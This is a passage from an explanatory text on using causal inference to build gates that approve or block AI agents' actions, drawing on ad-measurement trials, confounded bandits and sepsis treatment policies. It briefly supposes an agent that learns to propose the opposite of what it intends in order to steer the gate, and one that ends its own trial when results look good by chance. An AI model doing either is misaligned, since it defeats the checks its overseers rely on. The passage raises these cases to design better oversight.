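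Zhang obtains bounds by assuming that the outcome lies within known limits and that a small change in dose only slightly changes both a patient's expected outcome and the chance of receiving that dose at any given level of the hidden factor. Suppose that 70% of the patients who received 10 mg recovered, and that each extra milligram can change their recovery rate by at most 2 percentage points. Then between 66% and 74% of those patients would have recovered on 12 mg. Because the chance of receiving a dose also changes gradually, people on similar doses must have similar hidden characteristics where the records are dense, so the outcomes of one group are informative about the other.

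An earlier method combined these two steps using only two observed doses. Zhang uses every observed dose and proves that the resulting bounds on the outcome at each dose are sharp, even for doses outside the observed range. The analyst has to choose both rates of change and, as with Γ, cannot confirm them from the logs. If the true rates are higher than those chosen, the bounds will be too narrow and a gate could execute a harmful dose.

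A neural network can also learn to produce bounds. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, generate many random causal systems, including ones with hidden confounders, and simulate a dataset from each. They then train a network to predict each system's effect from its dataset. Systems with different effects can produce the same data, so the network outputs a range of possible values, whose ends serve as bounds. The user need not supply a graph, although the network could be trained to accept one.

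They tested it on systems with two yes/no variables, where the exact bounds are known. The comparison was a slower sampling method that needs a graph, so they ran it on every possible graph of two variables and combined the intervals. Averages over 100 runs were:

| Records | Width, network | Width, sampling method | Time, network | Time, sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 4 ms | 1,053 ms |
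| 100 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 9 ms | 1,146 ms |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 25 ms | 1,521 ms |

The network's intervals had 99% coverage with 10 records and 100% with more. Its speed would suit a gate that has to decide while an agent waits. But the proof that its intervals approach the true bounds assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, whereas a linear programme gives exact bounds for any set of frequencies. The way the network distributes probability within an interval also reflects the mix of systems used in training, so a gate should ignore where most of that probability lies. With two yes/no variables, the bounds on an effect are simple enough to calculate by hand, so the network would be more useful on larger graphs, which Bellot and Dhir did not test.

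## Search advertising at eBay: when only an experiment can decide

The cholestyramine trial gave useful bounds because it assigned the drug at random. eBay had no random assignment to rely on when it used its logs to judge its search advertising. The ads looked enormously profitable in the logs, and the company did not discover that it was losing money on them until it switched them off in part of the country.

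### Ads that reach people who already want to buy

A search ad is a paid link shown alongside a search engine's free results. The advertiser bids on keywords and pays for each click. eBay's software bid automatically on many millions of keywords. An AI agent managing the ad budget might propose spending more on a group of keywords, and a gate would need an estimate of how many sales the extra spending would cause.

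The hidden confounder is the intention to buy. Someone who searches for a used guitar probably wants one, which makes her more likely to click on an ad and more likely to buy from eBay whether or not she sees the ad. Because eBay paid per click, its advertising bill also rose whenever more people were shopping, such as before Christmas. In the causal graph, spending has both an arrow and a double-headed edge to sales, the same bow pattern as in the restart example.

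*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of field experiments that eBay ran to get around this. In the first, eBay stopped its ads for searches that included the word "eBay" on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines but kept them on Google for comparison. Clicks on the free link to eBay, usually just below the ad, replaced about 99.5% of the lost ad clicks, so these ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

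For all other keywords, eBay used the fact that Google lets advertisers choose where their ads appear. It switched the ads off in a random selection of about 30% of the 210 US media markets, then compared the change in sales there with the change in markets where the ads kept running. The estimated returns on the spending were:

| Method | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| Logs, no adjustment | Over 4,100% |
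| Logs, adjusting for market and date | Over 1,600% |
| Regional experiment | −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%) |

A return of 1,600% means that each dollar of advertising brings in 17 dollars, while −63% means that it brings in 37 cents. Adjusting for market and date removed more than half of the apparent return, but the estimate still had the wrong sign. The experiment's interval is wide because there are few media markets and their sales vary, so it is clearer that the ads lost money than how much they lost.

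The ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. eBay was unusually well known, so a smaller shop that few people would find without an ad could get a different result.

### Logs against trials at Facebook

eBay's analysts adjusted for little more than place and time, so better data might have given the right answer. Facebook offers a test of this, because it holds detailed records on its users and also runs randomised trials for advertisers. In these trials, chance assigns each targeted user to a test group or a control group. If the ad would have won the auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up instead.

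In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) tried to recover the results of 15 such trials from 2015 using only the test groups. Some people in a test group never see the ad, perhaps because they rarely log in, so an analyst can compare them with the people who do see it. Advertisers who run no trial have to rely on this kind of comparison.

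In one trial, a retailer's campaign had a lift of 73%, meaning that people who saw the ad bought 73% more often than they would have without it. But they bought 3.16 times as often as people in the test group who had not seen it, an apparent lift of 216%. (Gordon and colleagues print 316%, which seems to be the ratio of the two rates rather than the increase.) Matching users on age and gender still gave 222%. With the richest set of variables, five statistical methods gave lifts between 37% and 100%. One estimate was within a percentage point of the trial's 73%, but an advertiser without the trial could not have known which one.

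Another campaign had a lift of only 2.4% in the trial, but the closest log-based estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group saw that ad, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that Facebook's targeting had picked out the people most likely to buy. In a third campaign, most methods underestimated the lift. They gave a negative figure when the trial again showed 2.4%, so a gate that relied on them would have refused a beneficial ad. In half of the 15 studies, every method was off by a factor of three.

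A larger comparison followed. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 trials and more than 5,000 recorded features. They tested two methods. Matching compares users who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning also predicts who will buy, then estimates the effect from what the two predictions leave unexplained. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
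|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the trial than the raw comparison did, but not close enough. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), the published version, has slightly different final figures. It reports a median gap of 62 percentage points between double machine learning and the trial for purchases, where the median lift was 6%.

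### What richer logs could fix

Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". A program decides who sees an ad, so in principle the logs could hold every input to its decision. But the program runs a new auction each time an ad space comes up, and platforms typically discard most of the information it used. To correct for the selection, an analyst would need enough data to predict whether the ad entered each auction, whether it won and whether the user's screen displayed it. Gordon and colleagues doubt that a platform running billions of auctions a day could justify the storage and engineering, and they conclude that trials will remain necessary.

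Most AI agents take far fewer actions than that. An operator whose agent restarts a few hundred services a month can save everything the agent had access to when it made each choice. The operator could later use those records to adjust for confounding, as long as there is overlap.

In the earlier study, Gordon and colleagues examined how informative the missing data would have to be by simulating an extra variable that would bring the log-based estimate into line with the trial. In some campaigns, this variable had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined. For those campaigns, Γ would probably have been too low if chosen by removing one recorded variable at a time, as Kallus and Zhou did.

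A biased estimate does not always lead to a wrong decision, as Gordon and colleagues point out. Suppose a campaign raises purchases by 5%, but the estimate from the logs is 24%. If the campaign breaks even at 3%, the gate approves it with either figure. If it breaks even at 15%, relying on the logs leads to a false execution. Operators should therefore work out the break-even point before paying for a better estimate.

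### Two models, one set of logs

Better methods and larger samples cannot solve the problem in the restart example. The proof uses two structural causal models that produce exactly the same logs, even though the action has different effects in each.

Model A is the one used so far, in which engineers restart the service in 80% of mild incidents and 20% of severe ones. In model B, nothing confounds the data. Engineers restart the service in a random half of all incidents, and it recovers 68% of the time after a restart and 42% of the time without one.

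| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, recovery | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34% | 0.5 × 0.68 = 34% |
| Restart, no recovery | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.5 × 0.32 = 16% |
| No restart, recovery | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 21% | 0.5 × 0.42 = 21% |
| No restart, no recovery | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 29% | 0.5 × 0.58 = 29% |
| True effect of a restart | −10 points | +26 points |

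The first four rows cover everything the logs can show, and they are the same under both models. Any gate that decides from these logs alone therefore has the same probability p of executing the restart under either model. It makes a false execution with probability p if model A is true, and misses an opportunity with probability 1 − p if model B is true. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. This holds for any number of incidents and any algorithm, including a neural network.

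The effect of a restart is not identifiable, because both models fit the bow pattern but differ in that effect. Both fit because a double-headed edge allows for a hidden common cause without requiring it to have any influence.

### Hedges: the general pattern

For larger graphs, the three rules of the do-calculus settle the question without anyone having to invent a pair of models by hand. The first rule adds or drops an observation, the second replaces do(T) with an ordinary observation of T, and the third drops do(T). Each rule applies only if the graph passes a test.

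None of the three rules can remove the do() in the bow pattern. The second rule applies only if T and Y are unconnected after the analyst deletes the arrows that leave T, but T ↔ Y still connects them. The third applies only if they are unconnected after the analyst deletes every arrow into T, including T ↔ Y, but T → Y remains. The first rule applies only when there is another variable, and the pattern has none.

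Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved that the do-calculus is complete, meaning its three rules can derive every identifiable effect, so adding a fourth rule would not help. Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022) note in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* that fast algorithms can search for a derivation.

A structure called a hedge marks the effects that the rules cannot reach. Elahi, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Proxy Experiment Design for Causal Effect Identification*, give a definition that builds on districts. A district is a set of variables that double-headed edges connect, either directly or through other members of the set. To check the effect of T on Y:

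1. Delete T, then keep Y and every variable that still influences it. Split these into the largest possible districts.
2. For each of these districts, return to the full graph and look for a larger district that contains it, in which every variable influences the smaller district through arrows that stay inside the larger one. That larger district is a hedge.
3. If none of the districts has a hedge, the logs identify the effect. If any of them does, they do not.

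Applied to three versions of the restart graph, the check gives:

| Graph | Hedge | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| T → Y and T ↔ Y | T and Y together | No |
| Severity recorded, with arrows to T and Y, and T → Y | None | Yes |
| T → M → Y and T ↔ Y, with M recorded | None | Yes |

The last graph is the front-door case. A double-headed edge joins T and Y, but T influences Y only through M. No double-headed edge touches M, so M is not in the same district as T and Y, and no hedge forms. A hidden confounder is therefore not enough by itself to make an effect unidentifiable.

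Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl introduced hedges in 2006. In 2023, Shpitser pointed out that their definition did not exactly match the set of unidentifiable effects. Elahi and colleagues use a corrected definition that does.

### Settling the effect without randomising the action

When a gate finds a hedge, a trial of the action is the most direct remedy, but the operator may have cheaper ones.

The engineers could start recording severity without changing any of their decisions. If the pattern of decisions stayed the same, back-door adjustment would need about 670 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point harm at the two-sided 5% level. That is fewer than the 770 a simple randomised trial would need, because comparing incidents of the same severity also removes some of the noise. However, the severity column has to capture everything that influenced both the restart and the recovery,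 whereas randomisation works without anyone knowing what the confounders are.

The analyst can also use an instrument, as in the cholestyramine trial, or a natural experiment, which is an event outside the analyst's control that changes who receives the action for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, if a bug disables the restart button on randomly chosen machines for a week, incidents on those machines show what happens when nobody can restart them. But if the bug occurs only when the network is overloaded, comparing them with other machines would be biased, because the overload also affects recovery.

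Advertising platforms contain natural experiments too. They leave an advertiser's ads out of some auctions at random to spread its budget over the day. Gordon and colleagues list this as a promising source of evidence, but warn that the effect measured this way may not be the one the advertiser cares about. Auctions in which the budget was running short may differ from the rest.

The gate doesn't need a trial if the bounds already settle the decision, because a trial is worth running only if some possible result would change that decision.

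### Choosing what to randomise

Experimenting on the action itself can be expensive or impossible, but randomising a cheaper variable may be enough to make the action's effect identifiable. This is called a proxy experiment. In the simplest case, where step 1 above leaves a single district, the experiment has to randomise variables outside that district, including at least one from every hedge.

Akbari and colleagues give each variable a cost, which is infinite if nobody can change the variable, and look for the set with the lowest total cost that breaks every hedge. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set works, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds the lowest-cost set for every graph. Even guaranteeing a set close to the lowest cost is hard. Elahi and colleagues translate the problem into standard forms that existing software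 can solve. In their simulations, this was much faster than the earlier algorithm. With a dozen candidate variables and a single district, a program can try all 4,096 combinations.

As an example of a proxy, suppose a duty manager gives each alert a mark, Z, of urgent or routine. Engineers restart more often after urgent alerts, so Z → T. The manager responds to unrecorded signs of severity, so Z ↔ Y. Some shifts are quicker both to mark alerts as urgent and to restart, so Z ↔ T. The mark affects recovery only through restarts, and it is the engineers' only information about severity.

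Adjusting for Z does not work here because it blocks the path through the arrow from Z to T but opens the path T ↔ Z ↔ Y, where two arrowheads meet at Z. The three variables form a hedge. Randomising the mark removes both double-headed edges. The analyst can then compare incidents with and without a restart among alerts with the same mark, provided that some engineers restart and others do not under that mark. This does not require randomising the restarts themselves, and changing a mark is much easier than imposing a restart.

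In the original restart example, the engineers can judge severity for themselves, which restores the edge T ↔ Y. T and Y then form a hedge on their own. Y is the outcome, so T is the only member the experimenter can act on, and no proxy experiment identifies the effect. Without new measurements or further assumptions, someone has to randomise the restarts.

### What the restart trial would cost

The size of the trial depends on the question. All the figures below are for an 80% chance of getting the answer at the two-sided 5% level, if restarts lower recovery from 60% to 50%.

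| Question | Incidents in each group | Extra failures, compared with no restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the effect −10 points rather than +26? | About 30 | 3 |
| Is the effect below zero? | About 385 | About 39 |

The small trial can tell the two models apart because their effects differ by 36 points, but it would not establish that restarts do harm. With 30 incidents in each group, the 95% interval extends about 25 points either side of the estimate, so a typical interval would run from −35 to +15. That would be enough to reject restarting if a restart had to improve recovery by at least 20 points to be worthwhile. If any improvement would justify a restart, the operator would need the larger trial.

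The 39 extra failures are relative to a policy that the operator does not yet know is best. The engineers' usual practice leads to recovery in 55% of incidents. In the trial, half the incidents have a 50% chance of recovery and half have a 60% chance, which also averages 55%. The trial therefore loses no recoveries compared with usual practice, though running it takes work, and it gains about 39 compared with an agent that restarts every time. A gate that blocks experiments because they cause harm should also account for the harm that current practice causes.

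Many trials have to be very large. The median Facebook trial in the 2022 study had about 7.3 million users, yet a quarter of the results came from trials with less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift. An operator with a few hundred cases may never be able to measure an action's small effect on a rare outcome.

### Experimenting when a mistake could be permanent

An experiment carries out the action on real cases, so the experiment's safety depends on what happens if the action is harmful. CIVeX recommends an experiment only when the action is cheap and reversible, but reversibility depends partly on how people set up the experiment. Deleting a database is permanent if it is the only copy. If the operator has a backup and has tested that it restores correctly, the operator can try the deletion and undo it.

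How far the harm from an experiment can spread also matters. Nobody can undo a drug's effect on a patient, but a trial with a few consenting patients limits the damage to those patients. Sending a secret key to an outside server exposes the whole system the first time, so the experiment can't be run on a small scale. For such actions, a gate that cannot identify or usefully bound the effect has to abstain, however valuable the information would be.

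If an action can harm only the case it is applied to, a trial can start small. eBay kept its ads running in about 70% of markets, which limited the sales it could lose if the ads worked. An operator might let an agent restart one unimportant service first, then ten, then a hundred. The early stages are likely to reveal disastrous effects, but they include too few cases to measure modest ones well. For example, 50 attempts without an outage don't rule out a 1% outage rate, because an action with that rate has about a 61% chance of causing no outages in 50 attempts.

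A stopping rule, like the one used in the Women's Health Initiative, sets out in advance when to end a trial early. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference produces too many false alarms. If an action has no effect, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of producing a false alarm. Requiring a stricter level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, since stopping a harmless action too soon usually does less harm than continuing a dangerous one. An agent should not be able to decide when its own trial ends, because it could wait until its results looked good by chance.

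A simulator avoids real harm, but its results are only as accurate as its rules. If a team trains one on the restart logs without data on severity, it will reproduce the logs' bias however many trials the team runs. A test copy of the service is more useful because it could show directly that a restart drops working connections, although artificial traffic might not reproduce the failures that occur in live use.

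### From the trial to full deployment

A well-run trial measures the effect for the cases in it, at the trial's own time and scale. Gordon and colleagues caution that a lift measured at Facebook may not apply to a similar campaign later if market conditions change. They also assume that other advertisers do not react to the campaign. That is reasonable for a short, unannounced test, but it could fail if a large company permanently changed its advertising everywhere.

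Operations teams face the same difficulty. Restarting one server sends its traffic to the others, which have spare capacity. If an agent restarts 50 at once, the remaining servers may fail. A trial that randomises single servers would miss this. The untreated servers would also receive the extra traffic, which would distort the comparison. Randomising whole data centres, much as eBay randomised whole markets, would capture more of the effect but leave fewer units to compare.

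An operator can guard against such changes by continuing to randomise after approval. For example, it can withhold the restart in a random 5% of eligible incidents, keep comparing these with the rest, and withdraw approval if the benefit disappears. However, some of the incidents left without a restart would have benefited from one.

Running a separate trial for every proposal is impractical when an agent proposes thousands of different actions. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) describes a way to reuse earlier trials. It treats each past randomised campaign as a training example for a model that predicts the measured effect from the campaign's features, including the number of purchases that follow a click. The model can estimate the effect of campaigns that had no trial. Amazon uses a version of this to calibrate its advertising measurements,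 and Meta independently developed a similar approach.

A gate using this approach would learn from a library of trials on restarts, index changes and other operations. Its predictions would be trustworthy only for actions like those in the library. Companies that run trials may also differ from those that do not. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* presents its results as a proof of concept and recommends that platforms adopting the method test its predictions against trials the model has not used.

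## Two slot machines: when the average from an experiment is not enough

A randomised experiment gives the right average effect even when there is a hidden confounder. But a gate judges an action only after an agent has proposed it, and whatever led the agent to propose it may also affect the outcome. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) constructs an example in which a perfectly run experiment does not help choose between two actions, even though in each case one is much better than the other.

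### The greedy casino

A casino has found that sober gamblers prefer a quiet slot machine and drunk gamblers prefer a blinking one, but the gamblers don't know this about themselves. In the version in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), the machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. A gambler walks up to machine 1 and either plays it or moves to its neighbour, machine 2.

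Half the gamblers are drunk, and machine 1 is the blinking one half the time, so four situations are equally common. Sensors detect whether the gambler is drunk, and the casino sets the chance of winning to match:

| Gambler | Machine 1 | Gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
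| Drunk | Quiet | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

In every row, the gambler is drawn to the machine that pays less. The average chance of winning depends on how people choose:

Following the inclination: (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15%

Machine 1 for everyone: (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30%

Machine 2 for everyone: (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30%

Going against the inclination: (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45%

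In this example, the law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit players from the casino floor, assign them to machines at random and measure a payout rate of exactly 30%, so the casino passes. But its ordinary customers, who aren't assigned at random, win half as often. The inspectors' figure is correct for randomly assigned players but not for these customers.

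### Why standard learning algorithms fail

In a bandit problem, named after an old term for slot machines, a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts and learns from the results. Standard algorithms try each option, keep a running average of its payouts and gradually favour the option with the higher average. Bareinboim and colleagues ran four of these algorithms in the casino. Even after many plays, the algorithms picked the better machine no more often than they would have by chance.

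The algorithms failed because they chose a machine without regard to which one the gambler was inclined to play. Each running average therefore estimates P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) or P(Y=1 | do(T=2)), where T is the machine played and Y=1 is a win. Both probabilities are 30%, so the averages give no reason to prefer either machine. Logs of ordinary gamblers don't distinguish the machines either, since gamblers win 15% of the time whichever machine they choose.

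### The inclination as evidence

A gambler who feels drawn to machine 1 is either sober beside a quiet machine or drunk beside a blinking one. She doesn't know which, but machine 2 pays more in both situations. If she feels drawn to machine 2, she is in one of the other two situations, and machine 1 pays more in both. She can therefore infer enough about the hidden factors from her inclination to choose the better machine every time.

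Write I for the machine that the gambler is inclined to play. The quantity she needs is

P(Y=1 | do(T=2), I=1)

which is the chance of winning on machine 2 among people who were about to play machine 1. It is a counterfactual quantity, because it describes what these people would have won had they acted against their own choice. The full set is:

| Inclined to play | Wins on machine 1 | Wins on machine 2 |
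|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

The effect of playing machine 1 rather than machine 2 is −30 points among people inclined to play machine 1 and +30 points among the others. Statisticians call the first the effect of treatment on the treated. The two effects cancel in the average over everyone.

With only two actions, an analyst can work out the missing entries by combining the logs with an ordinary trial. Half the gamblers are inclined to play each machine, and those who follow an inclination to machine 1 win 15% of the time. If q is the win rate on machine 1 among people inclined to play machine 2, the trial's average must satisfy

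30% = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × q

so q = 45%. With three machines, the same equation would have two unknowns, one for each group inclined to play a different machine, and the analyst would need further data or assumptions.

### Recording the intended action before randomising

A modified trial can measure these quantities directly for any number of actions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe it as follows:

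1. Let the agent decide, but stop it before it acts, and store the action it intended.
2. Choose the action to carry out at random.
3. Record the outcome.
4. Average the outcomes separately for each combination of intended and executed action.

After the trial, the best action for a given intention is the one with the highest average in that group. An agent may change its mind while it deliberates, so the relevant intention is its last one before acting. For a language agent, this would be the tool call it submits to the gate.

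By the usual formula, about 33 plays in each of the four combinations in the casino, or roughly 130 in total, would give each comparison an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 15% and 45%. A trial that discards the intention would show no gap even after a million plays.

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each and counted the wins lost compared with a player who knew both hidden factors. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, lost about 150 wins per run, as expected from the gap between 45% and 30%. A version that treated the inclination as one more recorded variable lost 11. A third version, which also took the win rates for following an inclination from the logs and gave extra weight to the machine that looked better, lost about 1. Most of the gain therefore came from recording the inclination, though the logs, which seemed useless on their own, gave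 the algorithm useful starting estimates.

The modified trial has to overrule some of the agent's choices. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) argues that this is often impossible or unethical when the choice belongs to a patient or doctor. The paper proposes using records of whether patients follow an algorithm's recommendations, which partly reveal the hidden differences between them. These records can also mislead, because patients who take a treatment may be healthier to begin with, as with hormone therapy. Overruling an AI agent doesn't take away anyone's right to choose, but the trial still exposes people to actions selected at random.

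### An action that helps on average and harms when proposed

In a second casino, Bareinboim and colleagues changed the payouts so that the trial does favour one machine:

| Group | Wins on machine 1 | Wins on machine 2 | Effect of playing machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in a randomised trial | 35% | 37.5% | +2.5 points |
| People inclined to play machine 1 | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| People inclined to play machine 2 | 30% | 15% | −15 points |

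Suppose a gate relies on the trial and approves machine 2 whenever a gambler proposes it. Every approval then cuts the chance of winning from 30% to 15%. The benefit in the trial comes entirely from gamblers who would not have proposed machine 2.

The same thing could happen with service restarts. Suppose half of all failures come from a memory leak, where a restart raises the recovery rate by 40 points, and half from a failing disk, where it lowers the rate by 20. A trial on all failures would show an average benefit of 10 points. Now suppose that an error message the gate never receives prompts the agent to propose a restart in 80% of disk failures but only 20% of memory leaks. Among the restarts that the agent proposes, the average effect is

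0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 40 = −8 points

A trial for a gate should therefore record what the agent proposed in each case, including when it proposed doing nothing. If the operator cares only about whether to approve restarts, the trial can randomise only the incidents in which the agent proposes one. This gives the −8 points directly, but it would not reveal that the agent misses a 28-point benefit when it proposes no restart.

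Rovai's benchmark for CIVeX could not expose this kind of error. Each simulated action has the same effect in every case, so the experiments were bound to give the right answer for the cases in which an agent proposes the action.

Human inclinations can carry the same information. If an AI agent replaces the engineers, the decision no longer draws on their sense of how an incident looks. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a trade-off between autonomy and performance, in which a system that discards human judgement can do worse than one that takes a person's intended action as an input and sometimes overrules it. With enough data, the second kind of system never has to do worse than the best system that ignores the intention, because it can learn to ignore the intention too.

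### A safe action for every situation the gate cannot tell apart

An average may not be enough when a single mistake is unacceptable. *AI Harness*, a September preprint (Zhong and Zhu, 2026), gives a condition for certifying that a gate can keep a system safe in the worst case. The gate receives the agent's proposal and some telemetry (readings from the running system), then accepts the proposal, changes it or holds it back.

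For each combination of telemetry and proposal, the developer lists all the hidden situations that could have produced it. The gate has to respond the same way to all of them, since it cannot tell them apart. A guarantee is therefore possible only if the same response is available and safe in every situation on the list, however unlikely.

Checking the situations two at a time is not enough. Their example has three situations and three responses, to which the labels here add a concrete setting:

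| Hidden situation | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| A | Restart, reroute traffic |
| B | Reroute traffic, wait |
| C | Restart, wait |

Rerouting is safe in situations A and B, waiting in B and C, and restarting in A and C. No response is safe in all three, so a gate that cannot tell the situations apart cannot guarantee safety. Even abstaining is not a safe default, because waiting would harm the system in situation A.

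Any reading that rules out one of the three situations solves the problem, and the agent's proposal can be that reading. If the agent proposes rolling back an update only in situations A and B, that proposal rules out C, and the gate can safely reroute traffic. Zhong and Zhu prove that observing the proposal never makes it harder to find a safe response and sometimes makes finding one possible. The first casino has the same structure, with the better-paying machine in place of a safe response. Neither machine is better in all four situations, but the gambler's inclination rules out two situations, and one machine is better in both that remain.

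The guarantee depends on a correct list of what the agent might propose in each situation. If the list omits a possible proposal, the gate can rule out a situation that is actually occurring. A list that is too broad is also a problem. Suppose an agent proposes different actions at different stages of a task, and the developer merges the stages and treats every proposal as possible in every state. The gate must then account for combinations that never occur, and Zhong and Zhu construct a small system in which this removes every guarantee.

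The researchers also tested gates that sent language models' proposals to one of two servers, only one of which was the correct destination at any moment. The models' proposals stayed within the expected list in 428 of 450 cases, and the guarantee did not apply to the other 22. With telemetry showing which server was correct, the gate completed all 428 tasks. Without it, the gate completed none and broke no safety rule, because holding the proposal was the only response that was safe whichever server was correct. The proposals could not help, since the models had no information about the servers either. These results follow from how the researchers programmed the gates, so they illustrate the condition but don't show how often it would block a real agent.

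### When the proposal is worth recording

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl chose the casino's payouts so that the two machines would tie in the trial, but real cases will rarely produce an exact tie. The proposal can change a gate's decision only if it depends on a hidden factor and the action's effect varies with that factor. In the original restart example, engineers respond to severity, but a restart lowers recovery by 10 points in both mild and severe incidents. Recording the engineers' intentions would therefore improve predictions of recovery but would not change the decision about restarts.

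An AI agent's proposal adds information only if the agent responded to something the gate does not already use, such as a customer's message or a screenshot. Adjusting for all of the agent's logged inputs would also work, but a single proposed action is much easier to adjust for than a long transcript.

The results also apply only to the agent in the trial. A new version of the model may propose restarts in different situations, so the −8 points measured for the old version's proposals could be wrong for the new one's, even if the average effect of a restart has not changed. An agent that learns from the gate's decisions could cause the same problem without a new version. If it found that the gate reliably did the opposite of what it proposed, it might start proposing the opposite of what it intended.

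## Sepsis treatment: hidden confounding over a sequence of actions

The gates in the earlier cases judged one action at a time, but agents often take a series of actions, each depending on the results of the previous ones. Doctors do the same when they treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Researchers have used hospital records to train AI systems that recommend a sepsis treatment every few hours. A hidden confounder can influence every decision in the series, and the resulting errors multiply.

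### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat low blood pressure from sepsis with intravenous fluids and, if those are not enough, vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They still disagree about how to balance the two. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the training data, which came from 17,083 patients in intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The developers split each stay into four-hour blocks. For each block,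 the program places the patient in one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

The evidence for the program was that, in records the developers had held back from training, patients died less often when their doctors had given doses close to its suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* treats this as a sign that such programs can improve on clinicians' experience.

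Hidden confounding could produce the same pattern. Suppose two patients look identical in the records and the program suggests a low dose of vasopressor for both. A doctor notices that one has cold, mottled skin and gives that patient a higher dose than the program suggested. That patient is also more likely to die. Patients whose dose matched the suggestion would then survive more often, even if the dose made no difference.

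Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so their intensive-care records omit their other illnesses. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. Records may also omit a change in the aim of treatment. When doctors move a dying patient to comfort care, they withdraw drugs that they would otherwise continue. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that a learned policy may copy this pattern and could then withhold treatment from someone who might recover.

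Later studies have not removed the problem. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25% of the time and avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, while every learned policy withheld treatment less often. The further a policy departs from practice, the fewer records there are of patients treated as it recommends. The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* discusses another learned policy for fluids. The evidence for it was again that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given close to the recommended volume. The editorial adds that nobody had tested the policy prospectively, on new patients, which limited its clinical use. Researchers have also tested the AI Clinician's advice on 24 patient scenarios, but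 they measured its influence on prescriptions, not on survival.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ. Interpreting the estimate as a causal effect requires further assumptions, including that there is no hidden confounder at any step.

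The standard method gives each recorded stay a weight. For each decision, the analyst divides the chance that the new policy would have chosen the recorded action by the chance that the doctors chose it, given the recorded history. The weight of the stay is the product of these ratios:

weight = (new₁ / old₁) × (new₂ / old₂) × … × (new_T / old_T)

Suppose the new policy always recommends a particular dose, and doctors chose that dose half the time. Each matching decision has a ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and a decision that doesn't match has a ratio of zero. Ten matching decisions, or 40 hours of treatment, give a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Among 17,083 patients, about 17 would match throughout, and the estimate would depend entirely on them. In their experiments, Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps.

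### How the errors multiply

The hormone therapy case showed that, for a given Γ, a weight of W could really be as high as 1 + Γ(W − 1). For large weights, this is nearly Γ times too much or too little. Over a series of decisions, the errors multiply. With Γ = 1.5, the limits are:

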